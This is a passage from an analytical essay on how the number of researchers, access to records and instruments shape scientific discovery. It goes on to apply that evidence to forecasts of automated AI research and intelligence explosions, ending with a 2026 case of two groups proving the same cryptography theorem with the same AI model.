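It also shows how hard it is to change researchers' access to records while holding the number of researchers constant. A British chemist in 1917 had lost German journals and, in effect, German colleagues. For each side, the number of researchers whose results it could use had fallen sharply, so the same event could be described as a fall in S or as a loss of part of A.

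### Cell cultures and cheap books

Studies of particular collections come closer to showing what happens when only the records change. Many biology papers describe a new bacterial strain or cell line, and anyone who wants to build on the work needs a sample. Often the only way to get one is to write to the author, who may have moved, lost interest or let the culture become contaminated. Biological resource centres, which are records in a broad sense, keep samples, check their identity and send them to whoever orders them.

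Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern (2011) tested whether a centre makes research more useful or merely collects samples that are already useful. They studied samples that reached a centre years after the original paper, often because the collection that held them could no longer be kept where it was, so the timing had little to do with how promising the samples were. After the transfer, citations to the original papers rose by at least half compared with those to similar papers, and by some estimates more than doubled.

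Citations are a convenient measure, but relying on them is the main weakness of this evidence. Anyone who uses a cell line normally cites the paper that introduced it, so easier access increases citations almost automatically. Perhaps some of the researchers who cited these papers would otherwise have done equally good work with another cell line.

Cheaper books had similar effects. In 1942 the American government, which had taken control of enemy copyrights, let publishers reprint German science books without the copyright owners' permission. Some reprints were far cheaper than the originals. The price of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry, for example, fell from about $2,000 to $400. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser (2021) compared citations to the reprinted books with citations to Swiss books, which kept their copyright protection because Switzerland was neutral. A 10 per cent price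 cut was associated with roughly 40 per cent more citations.

Poorer universities accounted for much of the increase. Harvard could afford Beilstein at either price, but a chemist at a small college might have had no access to it before the price fell. The cheaper books may therefore have worked partly by letting more people do research at the frontier.

This study is open to doubt because Swiss books were an imperfect match. American interest in German chemistry might have risen during the war whatever the books cost, since the United States suddenly needed to make things it had once imported. And as with cell lines, a book can gain citations that would otherwise have gone to another book.

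### AlphaFold and the crystallographers

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation that studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures, and that their structures were more likely to be unlike anything already known. This suggests that the tool did not simply replace experiments.

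AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures can speed up X-ray crystallography by helping researchers estimate information the detector doesn't record. To calculate where a protein's atoms are, a crystallographer needs to know the strength of each scattered wave and where it is in its cycle (its *phase*), but the detector records only the strength. If the protein has a close relative of known shape, the crystallographer can use that shape to estimate the phases, calculate a rough structure and refine it. Without such a relative, they may have to grow new crystals containing heavy atoms, which can take months and often fails. A good prediction can be used in place of the relative's shape.

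This would explain why the gain was largest for unfamiliar proteins, which have no known relatives. In Price's orchard analogy, AlphaFold would have made each picker more likely to get an apple and also brought a few more apples within reach.

The true effect of AlphaFold could be well below 40 per cent. Laboratories chose whether to use it, and ambitious, well-equipped teams probably took it up first. Comparing similar researchers helps, but two laboratories with the same past output can have different plans. Better electron microscopes were also spreading at the time and would have raised output in some of the same laboratories.

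Even if the whole 40 per cent is real, it's hard to credit it to instruments rather than records, because DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the structures that biologists had been depositing in the Protein Data Bank since the 1970s. Thousands of people grew crystals to build that archive.

### Did separated scientists find the same things?

If the available tools and knowledge make discoveries inevitable, two groups of scientists who start with the same tools and knowledge should keep making the same discoveries after they lose contact. They should produce more multiples than before, because neither group would hear that the other had already made a discovery.

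The First World War provides a short version of this test. Iaria and his co-authors took the titles of scientific papers from a database that lists them all in English. They compared the titles using a program that can match them by subject even when they share no words. For each paper, they found the most similar titles from the author's own country, from allied countries and from enemy countries.

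According to Clancy, before 1914 the title of an American paper was about as similar to the closest German titles as to the closest American ones. During the war, American and German titles became less similar each year. This stopped after the war, but the titles did not become as similar as before, even after the boycott of German scientists ended. The similarity between American titles and those from allied countries changed much less.

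We would not expect this drift if both sides were making the same discoveries in the same order, as each became possible. But titles show what people were studying, and two groups can study different things for a while and still end up with the same discoveries. War work may also explain part of the drift. For instance, Germany was under blockade, so its chemists had to find substitutes for imports that British chemists could still buy.

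From the 1930s and through the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian, and for long periods the authorities opened their letters abroad and restricted their travel. As a result, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in very different fields. In the late 1980s, Americans published about three times as many mathematics papers as the Soviets, but the Soviets published 40% more on integral equations.

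Borjas and Doran attribute this mostly to which subjects a few influential people happened to start. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school around probability and related subjects in Moscow, and his student Vladimir Arnold later founded symplectic topology, a branch of geometry that grew out of mechanics. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same for the topology of manifolds (curved spaces of any number of dimensions). Borjas and Doran write that this work was "never replicated in the Soviet Union".

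When contact resumed, each side had things to learn from the other. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, came from a community that had done a lot of work on such problems.

Mathematics is a good subject for this test because it needs little equipment. Equipment can still explain some of the differences between fields. The Soviet Union spent relatively little on fields that needed machines, and it lagged in computer science. Politics also mattered. One American who knew Soviet mathematicians thought they avoided statistics because handling sensitive official data was dangerous.

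Soviet and North American researchers also made some of the same discoveries independently. In Leningrad in 1939, Leonid Kantorovich worked out the main ideas of linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources. George Dantzig developed it independently in the United States in 1947. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow each showed that a fast method for solving one puzzle about logic would also give fast methods for many other problems. Computer scientists call this the Cook–Levin theorem.

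The separation was never complete. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, although translation did not guarantee that anybody would read them. In January 1962, NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII had found a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations had reported it in 1960 and 1961. Once both countries could send detectors far enough into space, both found the belt within about two years, as one would expect if instruments set the pace. But the Americans also rediscovered it partly because the translations had not alerted NASA to the Soviet finding.

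A few examples from each side don't show how common such matches were. Clancy points out that the low rates of duplication, taken literally, imply that an isolated United States would not have found most Soviet ideas. If each side had ideas at a steady rate from 1945 to 1990, and the other side had a 2 to 3 per cent chance of finding any given idea each year, each would have missed 54 to 66 per cent of the other's ideas by 1990. If important ideas had a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, each side would have missed 21 per cent of those. The real shares missed could be higher, because the yearly chances come from scientists who were competing with the whole world rather than one side of it.

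Borjas and Doran found no large change in total American mathematics papers or citations after the Soviet Union collapsed, although one might have expected a surge if Americans had been missing most Soviet ideas. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas had already crossed the Iron Curtain, or that Americans had found them independently. The ideas Americans lacked could also have been mostly minor, or too specialised for them to use quickly.

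Clancy proposes a better test, which is to take the 100 most highly cited Soviet mathematics papers that had not reached the West and count how many had an American counterpart. No one seems to have done this. Besides helping to test whether discoveries are inevitable, the count would give an estimate of how much was left to find in mathematics, as Harwit's comparison of telescopes did for astronomy.

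If 20 of the 100 had a counterpart, for example, and Soviet discoveries were a fair sample of what was within reach, the Americans had found about 20 per cent of it. In Price's orchard, that gives a λ of 0.89, so extra mathematicians would mostly have found something new. If 80 of the 100 had a counterpart, λ would be 0.40. The two sides' different specialities suggest that the number was closer to 20 than to 80, at least for ordinary work. But they could also mean that each side had exhausted its own favourite subjects and ignored the other's, in which case extra people would have helped only if they changed subject.

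### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The largest percentages come from changes in access, which might suggest that records matter most. The columns below show why that doesn't follow:

| Event | Size of the change | Measured effect | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals in Germany and Austria | 10% of scientists | −0.2 standard deviations, lasting | output of a department |
| Bombing | 10% of physical capital | −0.05 standard deviations, temporary | output of a department |
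| Soviet mathematicians | émigrés' papers equal to 4–6% of the forecast total | −2% or +4%, neither clearly different from zero | papers in a whole country |
| German Jewish chemists | émigrés arrive in a field | +31% | patents by Americans in that field |
| First World War | delays of months to over a year | −85% | share of citations to the other side |
| Biological resource centres | sample becomes easy to order | at least +50% | citations to one paper |
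| German science books | 10% lower price | about +40% | citations to one book |
| AlphaFold 2 | laboratory uses it | over +40% | new structures per researcher |

A 4 per cent rise in the output of all American mathematicians would add far more to science than a 40 per cent rise in citations to one book, even if every extra citation reflected a discovery that nobody would otherwise have made. The narrower the unit studied, the easier it is to find a large percentage gain, and the more likely that some of the gain came at the expense of a neighbouring book, field or department.

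Only the effects of the dismissals and the bombing are on the same scale, so only they give a direct ratio between people and equipment. But that ratio compares the particular people and buildings that each department lost. A tenth of the staff may have been much more or less valuable than a tenth of the physical capital, and Waldinger's figures do not show which was cheaper to replace.

### Eminent scientists and average ones

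The dismissed German scientists were, on the whole, more highly cited than the ones who stayed. The Soviet mathematicians who moved to America were also exceptional. Between 1992 and 2008 they published nearly four times as many papers as American mathematicians, an average of 20 more each. Among American mathematicians with at least one paper between 1978 and 2008, the most common number of papers was one, and the most common number of citations was zero.

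Because scientists' output is so unequal, changes in headcount of the same size can have very different effects on total output. A department of 100 scientists might write 100 papers a year, with 10 eminent members writing 60 and the other 90 writing 40. If the eminent members leave, headcount falls by 10 per cent and output by 60 per cent. If the department instead hires 10 more people like the other 90, headcount rises by 10 per cent and output by 4.4 per cent. An economist who calculated λ from headcount would get about 9 from the departures and about 0.5 from the hiring, although nobody here duplicates anyone's work or waits for equipment.

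Counting papers or citations instead of people could correct for this, as Waldinger's interest in the quality of scientists suggests. But eminent scientists also affect the people around them, in different ways. Borjas and Doran summarise three earlier studies. In Germany, doctoral students did worse after losing an eminent supervisor, but Waldinger found that the colleagues left behind did not become less productive. Azoulay, Zivin and Wang found that a star scientist's co-authors became much less productive after the star died. An average newcomer would not replace the training or the partnership that these students and co-authors lost.

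However, if eminent scientists mostly work on important problems, where duplicate discoveries are common, losing them could harm science less than their citations suggest, and an average newcomer who works on a neglected subject might add more than expected. Merton thought that enough lesser scientists could do the work of a Kelvin, but none of these experiments tested this, because none replaced a few great scientists with many ordinary ones.

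They also involved small changes. The 336 Soviet émigrés amounted to about 1 per cent of the 29,392 American mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's sample. Even a precise estimate of the effect of such a small change would be of little use in predicting the effect of a tenfold increase.

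## How forecasts of machine research turn researcher numbers into speed

Forecasts of automated AI research have to predict what happens when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold or more. Most start from r, the ratio λ/β, because forecasters can estimate r, but not λ, from past growth rates.

### The simplest loop

In the simplest loop, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. Progress then speeds up if r exceeds 1.

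Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model in which progress consists of papers. At the start, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months the chips can therefore run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each later doubling needs:

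| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (slowing case) | Months taken | Papers needed (accelerating case) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the slowing case, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as much research as the last, but the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, so the doublings come faster. Taken literally, the model then reaches infinite efficiency eight months after the start. Forethought calls this acceleration a software intelligence explosion. It would have to stop eventually, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason why that limit should lie just above human ability.

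Here r is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. It is about 0.6 in the slowing case and about 1.7 in the accelerating case.

### Estimates of r

Since no AI system has yet replaced all the researchers, estimates of r come from human ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compared efficiency gains in several kinds of software with the number of people working on them. Forethought collects these estimates and adds a rough one for algorithms in general:

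| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year divided by the growth of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 per cent a year. Eth and Davidson advise treating it with particular caution. Nearly half of the algorithm families in the data hardly improved, so their r would be close to zero.

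Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these fields to leading AI systems, and they adjust its figure of 1.4 in three ways. They raise it by up to a factor of two because gains from better training multiply with gains from other sources, such as fine-tuning or software that lets a model use tools. They raise it by perhaps another factor of two because new abilities matter as well as efficiency. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power grew each year, whereas they assume it stays fixed in the loop.

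The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the critical value of 1 is well inside the final range. The cut for compute could also be too small. Researchers may have been finding the easiest improvements at each new scale of computing, which nobody could have found or used on smaller machines. If the number of chips stops growing, new improvements of this kind would stop appearing, and the past rate of discovery would be a poor guide to the future rate.

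### Why λ still matters

Even a precise value of r would not determine how fast research goes. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, and roughly guesses that full automation would at first shorten this to a month or two. By these figures, a workforce orders of magnitude larger would make progress only three to six times as fast. If the workforce grows a thousandfold, that speedup corresponds to a λ of 0.16 to 0.26, though a shortage of compute for experiments could partly explain the low value.

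The projections for what follows are less cautious. Starting from a doubling time of one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last if r is 0.7. With an r of 3, each takes only 63 per cent as long. These are the ratios for λ = 1, and the chart based on them leaves out the "stepping on toes" effect, the economists' term for researchers duplicating or obstructing one another's work. For other values of λ, the ideas production function implies that each doubling takes 2^(λ/r − λ) times as long as the one before. Here is the result for ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient:

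| r | λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 37% shorter | 80 days |
| 3 | 0.2 | 9% shorter | 7 months |
| 0.7 | 1 | 35% longer | 4.4 years |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 6% longer | 13 months |

Whether r exceeds 1 matters a great deal when λ = 1. It matters much less when λ = 0.2, because the "explosion" takes seven months and the "fizzle" takes thirteen, and someone would prepare for either in much the same way. The two are this close because a low λ with the same r implies a low β, which means that extra researchers add little but progress also hardly gets harder.

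All four rows assume that the first doubling takes a month. If λ is low, automation may not get progress up to that speed.

### Compute as the instrument of AI research

A researcher with an idea for a better way to train AI models usually has to train one to find out whether the idea works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of its models. Extra copies of an automated researcher would lengthen the queue to run experiments, unless the copies could find a way to do without some of them.

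Whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from how much of each OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, the price of computing fell relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with computing should respond by buying far more computing per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should barely change the ratio.

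They ran the test in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured compute in ordinary units, the elasticity was 2.58, which means compute and labour are good substitutes. When they instead counted *frontier experiments*, the number of trial runs as large as the company's leading model that its research compute could support, the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that compute and labour have to be used in fixed proportions.

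The two versions give different results because the price of a unit of computing fell while the price of a full-sized experiment rose. Suppose a unit of computing becomes ten times cheaper while the leading model becomes a hundred times larger. A full-sized experiment then costs ten times as much. In the first version, which uses the price per unit of computing, the companies bought much more computing as it got cheaper, as they would if it could stand in for staff. In the second, which uses the price per experiment, experiments became much more expensive, and the companies kept paying for them instead of relying more on staff.

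Whitfill and Wu prefer the second version but rightly don't put much weight on it. They had no record of how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was a constant multiple of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This comes close to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

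A low elasticity would make the loop much harder to sustain. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. But then a constant number of human researchers would already be producing an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute. If an improved method could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments that once needed a data centre. Labour and experiments would then both grow with A, and neither would have to limit the other. But if companies use the same improvements to train bigger leading models, and only experiments at that size are informative, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

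So the dispute is largely about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, which supports the optimists. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others, who found that training algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones. Some of the best ideas may therefore show little benefit in a small test.

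### When AI does only part of the work

The simplest loop also assumes that AI can do every research task. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who earlier described the burden of knowledge, models fields where it can't. In his model, the speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the tasks it doesn't perform hold up the others.

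An invented example with the strictest kind of bottleneck shows how the AI's speed and the share of work it takes over interact. A project consists of tasks that must be done one after another and take 100 days in total. AI takes over tasks that used to fill 80 of those days and does them a thousand times as fast, in about two hours. The project still takes about 20 days, so research is only about 5 times as fast. Doubling the AI's speed would save about an hour, while letting it take over tasks that fill half of the remaining 20 days would save about ten days.

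*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds the same distinction into the feedback loop. It defines *capability* as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* as how much research AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. Efficiency gains are comparable to growth in the number of automated researchers. These are the gains the simplest loop counts, and they are worth an hour in the example above.

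In a footnote to *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) report a similar calculation for the whole economy by Charles Jones, the economist behind the 1995 growth model. Thinking work accounts for roughly a third of output. If machines did all of this work, in unlimited amounts, output would rise by only 50 per cent, because the other two-thirds would limit it.

These results depend on adding up the time each task takes. Agrawal and colleagues' own model of science has four stages, from choosing a question to testing an answer, and it multiplies the productivities of the stages. In that model, becoming ten times as productive at generating ideas makes science ten times as productive, even if testing gets no faster. Adding seems right for an AI system that does the same steps faster, but multiplying is closer to the truth for one that picks better things to test, because a laboratory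 that can run only twenty trials a year gets more out of them if more of them are worth running.

### Limits on working in parallel

Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard equation fails when the number of researchers becomes very large. Under that equation, with any constant λ above zero, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress, and a low λ only raises the number needed.

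His counterexample is a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of engineers with only today's tools could do that in ten minutes. They would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, and they would probably need several rounds before the factory worked better.

Trammell therefore adds another input, *parallelization technology*, which is whatever lets researchers divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time, and combine the results. For the factory, it might be a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once. For AI research, he gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of several AI agents on one project. At any moment, the existing parallelization technology sets a ceiling on research effort, and any effort above it is wasted. He thinks the number of researchers has usually been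 the tighter limit until now. If so, the historical data contain very little information about where the ceiling is.

Trammell sees at least two reasons why AI research has a speed ceiling. Experiments involve computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment shorter. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Copies of an AI system can share code and logs without years of training, and Trammell expects a large one-time rise in the ceiling when they replace people. But he considers today's copies too alike, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr.

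The loop's outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises as technology improves, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. The figures below come from a simplified version of his model, with λ = 1, r = 2 and the ceiling already binding, and are not his own.

| Case | Rise in the ceiling each time software efficiency doubles | Rate of progress after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling keeps up with research inputs, so the standard result holds | 100% | 32 times higher |
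| The ceiling lags behind research inputs but more than offsets the rising difficulty of ideas, so an explosion happens more slowly | 68% | 6 times higher |
| The ceiling only just offsets the rising difficulty, so growth is steady | 41% | unchanged |

If the ceiling rises more slowly than in the last row, progress slows, even though an r of 2 would produce an explosion in the simplest loop. An r below 1 rules out an explosion in Trammell's model too. His argument therefore makes an explosion slower or less likely than the standard models suggest, but never more likely.

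Training a model is a familiar example of a sequence that extra researchers can't shorten. Leading models have needed months of training, and each generation of AI researchers might have to wait that long for the next. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to save time. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train its next model with 10 times as much effective computing and still finish in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. In Trammell's terms, they assume that better algorithms also raise the ceiling.

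### A thousandfold jump, worked through

Suppose the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold overnight, software efficiency was doubling every six months before the jump, and compute for experiments is not a constraint. The ceiling in the third and fourth rows is invented. The last row applies Price's orchard model to a field where 3 per cent of discoveries were multiples before the jump.

| Assumption | Speed-up just after the jump | New doubling time | Doubling time if the jump were ten-thousandfold |
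|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1,000 times | 4 hours | 26 minutes |
| λ = 0.5 | 32 times | 6 days | 2 days |
| λ = 1, but only 100 times today's number can work usefully | 100 times | 2 days | 2 days |
| λ = 0.5, with the same ceiling | 10 times | 18 days | 18 days |
| Price's orchard | 17 times | 11 days | 11 days |

The first row is not believable, because many of the experiments needed to double the efficiency of AI software take longer than four hours. But the estimates of r give no evidence against it, because all five rows are compatible with an r of either 2 or 0.5.

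The orchard also has a ceiling, but whereas Trammell's researchers get stuck because they can't divide up the work, Price's pickers run out of apples. How long the fast pace lasts would again depend on how quickly new discoveries come within reach. The 3 per cent is a guess, because nobody has measured the share of multiples in AI research with the methods used for proteins.

A company near either ceiling would gain very little from running more copies. It would do better to use its chips for something else, such as making each copy more capable or building tools to coordinate them.

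### If automation keeps advancing

Trammell writes that automation "will doubtless greatly accelerate innovation in many domains", AI included, and names ways it could do so without more researchers. Each copy of an AI researcher may become more intelligent much faster than people do. AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competitors, and developers should eventually be able to train copies to think differently from one another. These arguments are somewhat persuasive because a limit on the gains from adding researchers doesn't apply to improvements in their quality. However, even an AI researcher with excellent judgement has to wait for its experiments to finish.

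Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give a broader reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has two feedback loops. Progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive, and AI raises economic output, part of which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the rising difficulty of finding ideas. A simple simulation based on recent trends, with software research fully automated and 5 per cent of tasks automated in other sectors, produces a singularity (growth without limit) within six years.

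They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. In the 100-day project, for example, if AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks every year, the 20 days of human work fall to 10, then 5, then 2.5, and research speed doubles each year even though human work remains the bottleneck. That bottleneck holds progress back for long only if some tasks continue to require humans.

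Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also let automation advance within their model, but they get a very different result. Agrawal and colleagues report that Jones and Tonetti's calibrated model puts output only 4 per cent above its old path after 20 years, and 19 per cent above after 40. In that model, human labour, which improves slowly, still does the tasks that limit output. The models differ in other ways too, but much of the gap between six years and several decades seems to come from assumptions about how fast the last human tasks disappear. We can't use the history of science to settle how fast that will happen, because nobody has automated research before.

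The economic loop also eventually eases the shortage of compute. A company that earns more from better AI can buy more chips, so K, the stock of instruments, catches up with S. But the company has to order the chips and build data centres for them, so this loop is slower than the one through software.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, without more staff or chips. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and follow a small improvement around the loop:

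1. One per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms r per cent more efficient. They take r to be 1, since algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled.
2. One per cent more efficient algorithms raise a model's score by about 0.065 points.
3. The higher score makes research more productive, by an unknown amount per point.

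The loop sustains itself if its last step raises research effort by at least the initial one per cent. For that to happen, each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by at least about 15 per cent (1 divided by 0.065).

The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. There was no conclusive evidence that the earlier model made engineers faster. In a survey published in 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

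The conclusion is sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and putting these into the same formula changes the answer considerably. The last column shows how much research effort would have had to grow over the same 16 points for the loop to sustain itself:

| Yearly gain in the efficiency of algorithms | r, if research inputs triple each year | Growth in research effort needed |
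|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | about 800-fold |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 19-fold |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | 1 | 12-fold |
| 3.5 times (all improvements combined) | 1.1 | 9-fold |
| 10 times (all improvements combined, another estimate) | 2.1 | 3-fold |

The fourfold gain falls short of the threshold in every row except the last, where it exceeds it. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is very likely an overestimate, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. It also describes people's own tasks, and labour is only one part of research effort. But it is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising, so the gain from the latest models may well be closer to the threshold than the average is.

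In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee one either. AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others, such as those where a program can check the result quickly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. Training would still need about half as much computing as before. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

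All this treats AI research as though one organisation did it. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that spread between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single developer is. As in the argument for records, the effect depends on whether one laboratory can use what another has found. A company could therefore correctly find that its own feedback loop is too weak to self-amplify and still be part of an accelerating industry.

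### How developers could measure the missing numbers

An AI developer can change the number of researchers on purpose, while governments and historians had to wait for a war or a collapse. Trammell proposes giving the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, to groups of AI agents of increasing size and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. Every group would start with the same knowledge, so β couldn't explain early differences between them, and the results would show where extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling can rise.

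Cunningham and colleagues would like developers to randomly vary how much labour and experimental computing their research teams get, to measure how well one replaces the other. They admit that this is expensive. A cheaper version uses AI agents as the labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. Their answers would be guesses about λ. These may be no more accurate than the guesses of the structural biologists who put their chance of being scooped at nine times the true figure.

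## What AI researchers have shown so far about numbers and duplication

In July 2026, two groups of cryptographers submitted preprints proving the same theorem, 3 hours and 18 minutes apart. Both had given the problem to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a newly released OpenAI system that by default runs four AI agents in parallel. Neither group had seen the other's proof.

Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* traces the coincidence to a talk earlier that month at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, and Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, both heard the speaker pose an open question about unclonable encryption. Sahai worked on it with Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara, and they submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. California time. Ragavan submitted his in the early afternoon. He had also sent his proof to a friend, Yao-Ting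 Lin, who happened to be meeting with his adviser, Ananth, and heard about the other proof from that meeting.

Unclonable encryption stores a message in qubits (the quantum version of bits), which nobody can copy perfectly. An attacker intercepts the message before the key is public and tries to split it between two accomplices so that both can read it once they have the key. If the message is a single bit, the accomplices can both be right half the time by agreeing on a guess, so the aim is to keep their success rate as close to 50 per cent as possible. In the scheme that both groups found, the key is a list of measurements, one for each qubit, and the receiver multiplies the results to recover the bit. With 20 qubits, the accomplices succeed at most 50.05 per cent of the time.

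Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, calls another group's construction and proof "essentially identical" to his own. The two groups allowed slightly different sets of keys and proved one lemma differently. They have since merged their papers.

Shortly before posting, Ananth remembered that he had seen the scheme before. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction that his AI system first proposed. Their version allowed only keys that anticommute with one another, which limits it to at most 41 keys for 20 qubits. An attacker who bets on one of 41 keys already succeeds 51.2 per cent of the time. The new scheme has about a trillion keys, and the proof shows that no attack does much better than guessing. Broadbent told Scientific American that the field had more or less handed over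 the problem "on a silver platter".

### Whether this was an independent discovery

The two groups' discovery was independent by the usual definition, since neither had seen the other's work. But they worked on the same question, drew on the same literature and used the same AI model. Van 't Hoff and Le Bel had come from the same laboratory, but each did his own reasoning, whereas here one trained network produced both proofs. The merged paper, *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), states that people asked the question and AI came up with the approach.

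The groups used the model differently. Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a UCLA system that makes AI models pursue and criticise possible solutions. Ragavan let his agents work in rounds of two hours, then checked their progress and redirected them. In the first few rounds they proved only weak bounds, mostly with a standard method for such problems. He pushed them to look for a simpler proof, and they found a complete one in the sixth round. The two approaches led to nearly the same proof, which suggests that the model, or the problem itself, mattered more than the people directing the model.

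A third group, Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi (2026), studied the same family of schemes at the same time in *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*. They started from an idea they had in May without AI, and got only partial proofs of security, with some help from older AI models. So people could reach the construction without AI, but they lacked a full proof that it was secure.

The timing also seems to reflect a new instrument. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, much as Crookes had his residue for ten years before he looked at it through a spectroscope. With the new model, the result came about two weeks after the idea. Other cryptographers had published several partial solutions in the meantime, so better records helped as well as the model.

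The second group did not make the theorem appear any sooner. Without Ananth and Sahai, it would have appeared 3 hours and 18 minutes later. But nobody knows how many other people gave the model this problem and got nothing, so this coincidence, like the invention of the telephone, can't show how often discoveries are duplicated.

The papers that followed show that once a result like this is out, many people can see the next step, and cryptographers can duplicate each other without using the same AI model. Within days, Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf (2026), in *Statistically secure uncloneable encryption of arbitrary messages*, extended the result from one bit to messages of any length, and they say they used no AI tools. Part of their work overlaps with *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026), which lists two other concurrent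 papers that prove closely related theorems.

### The apple-picking model

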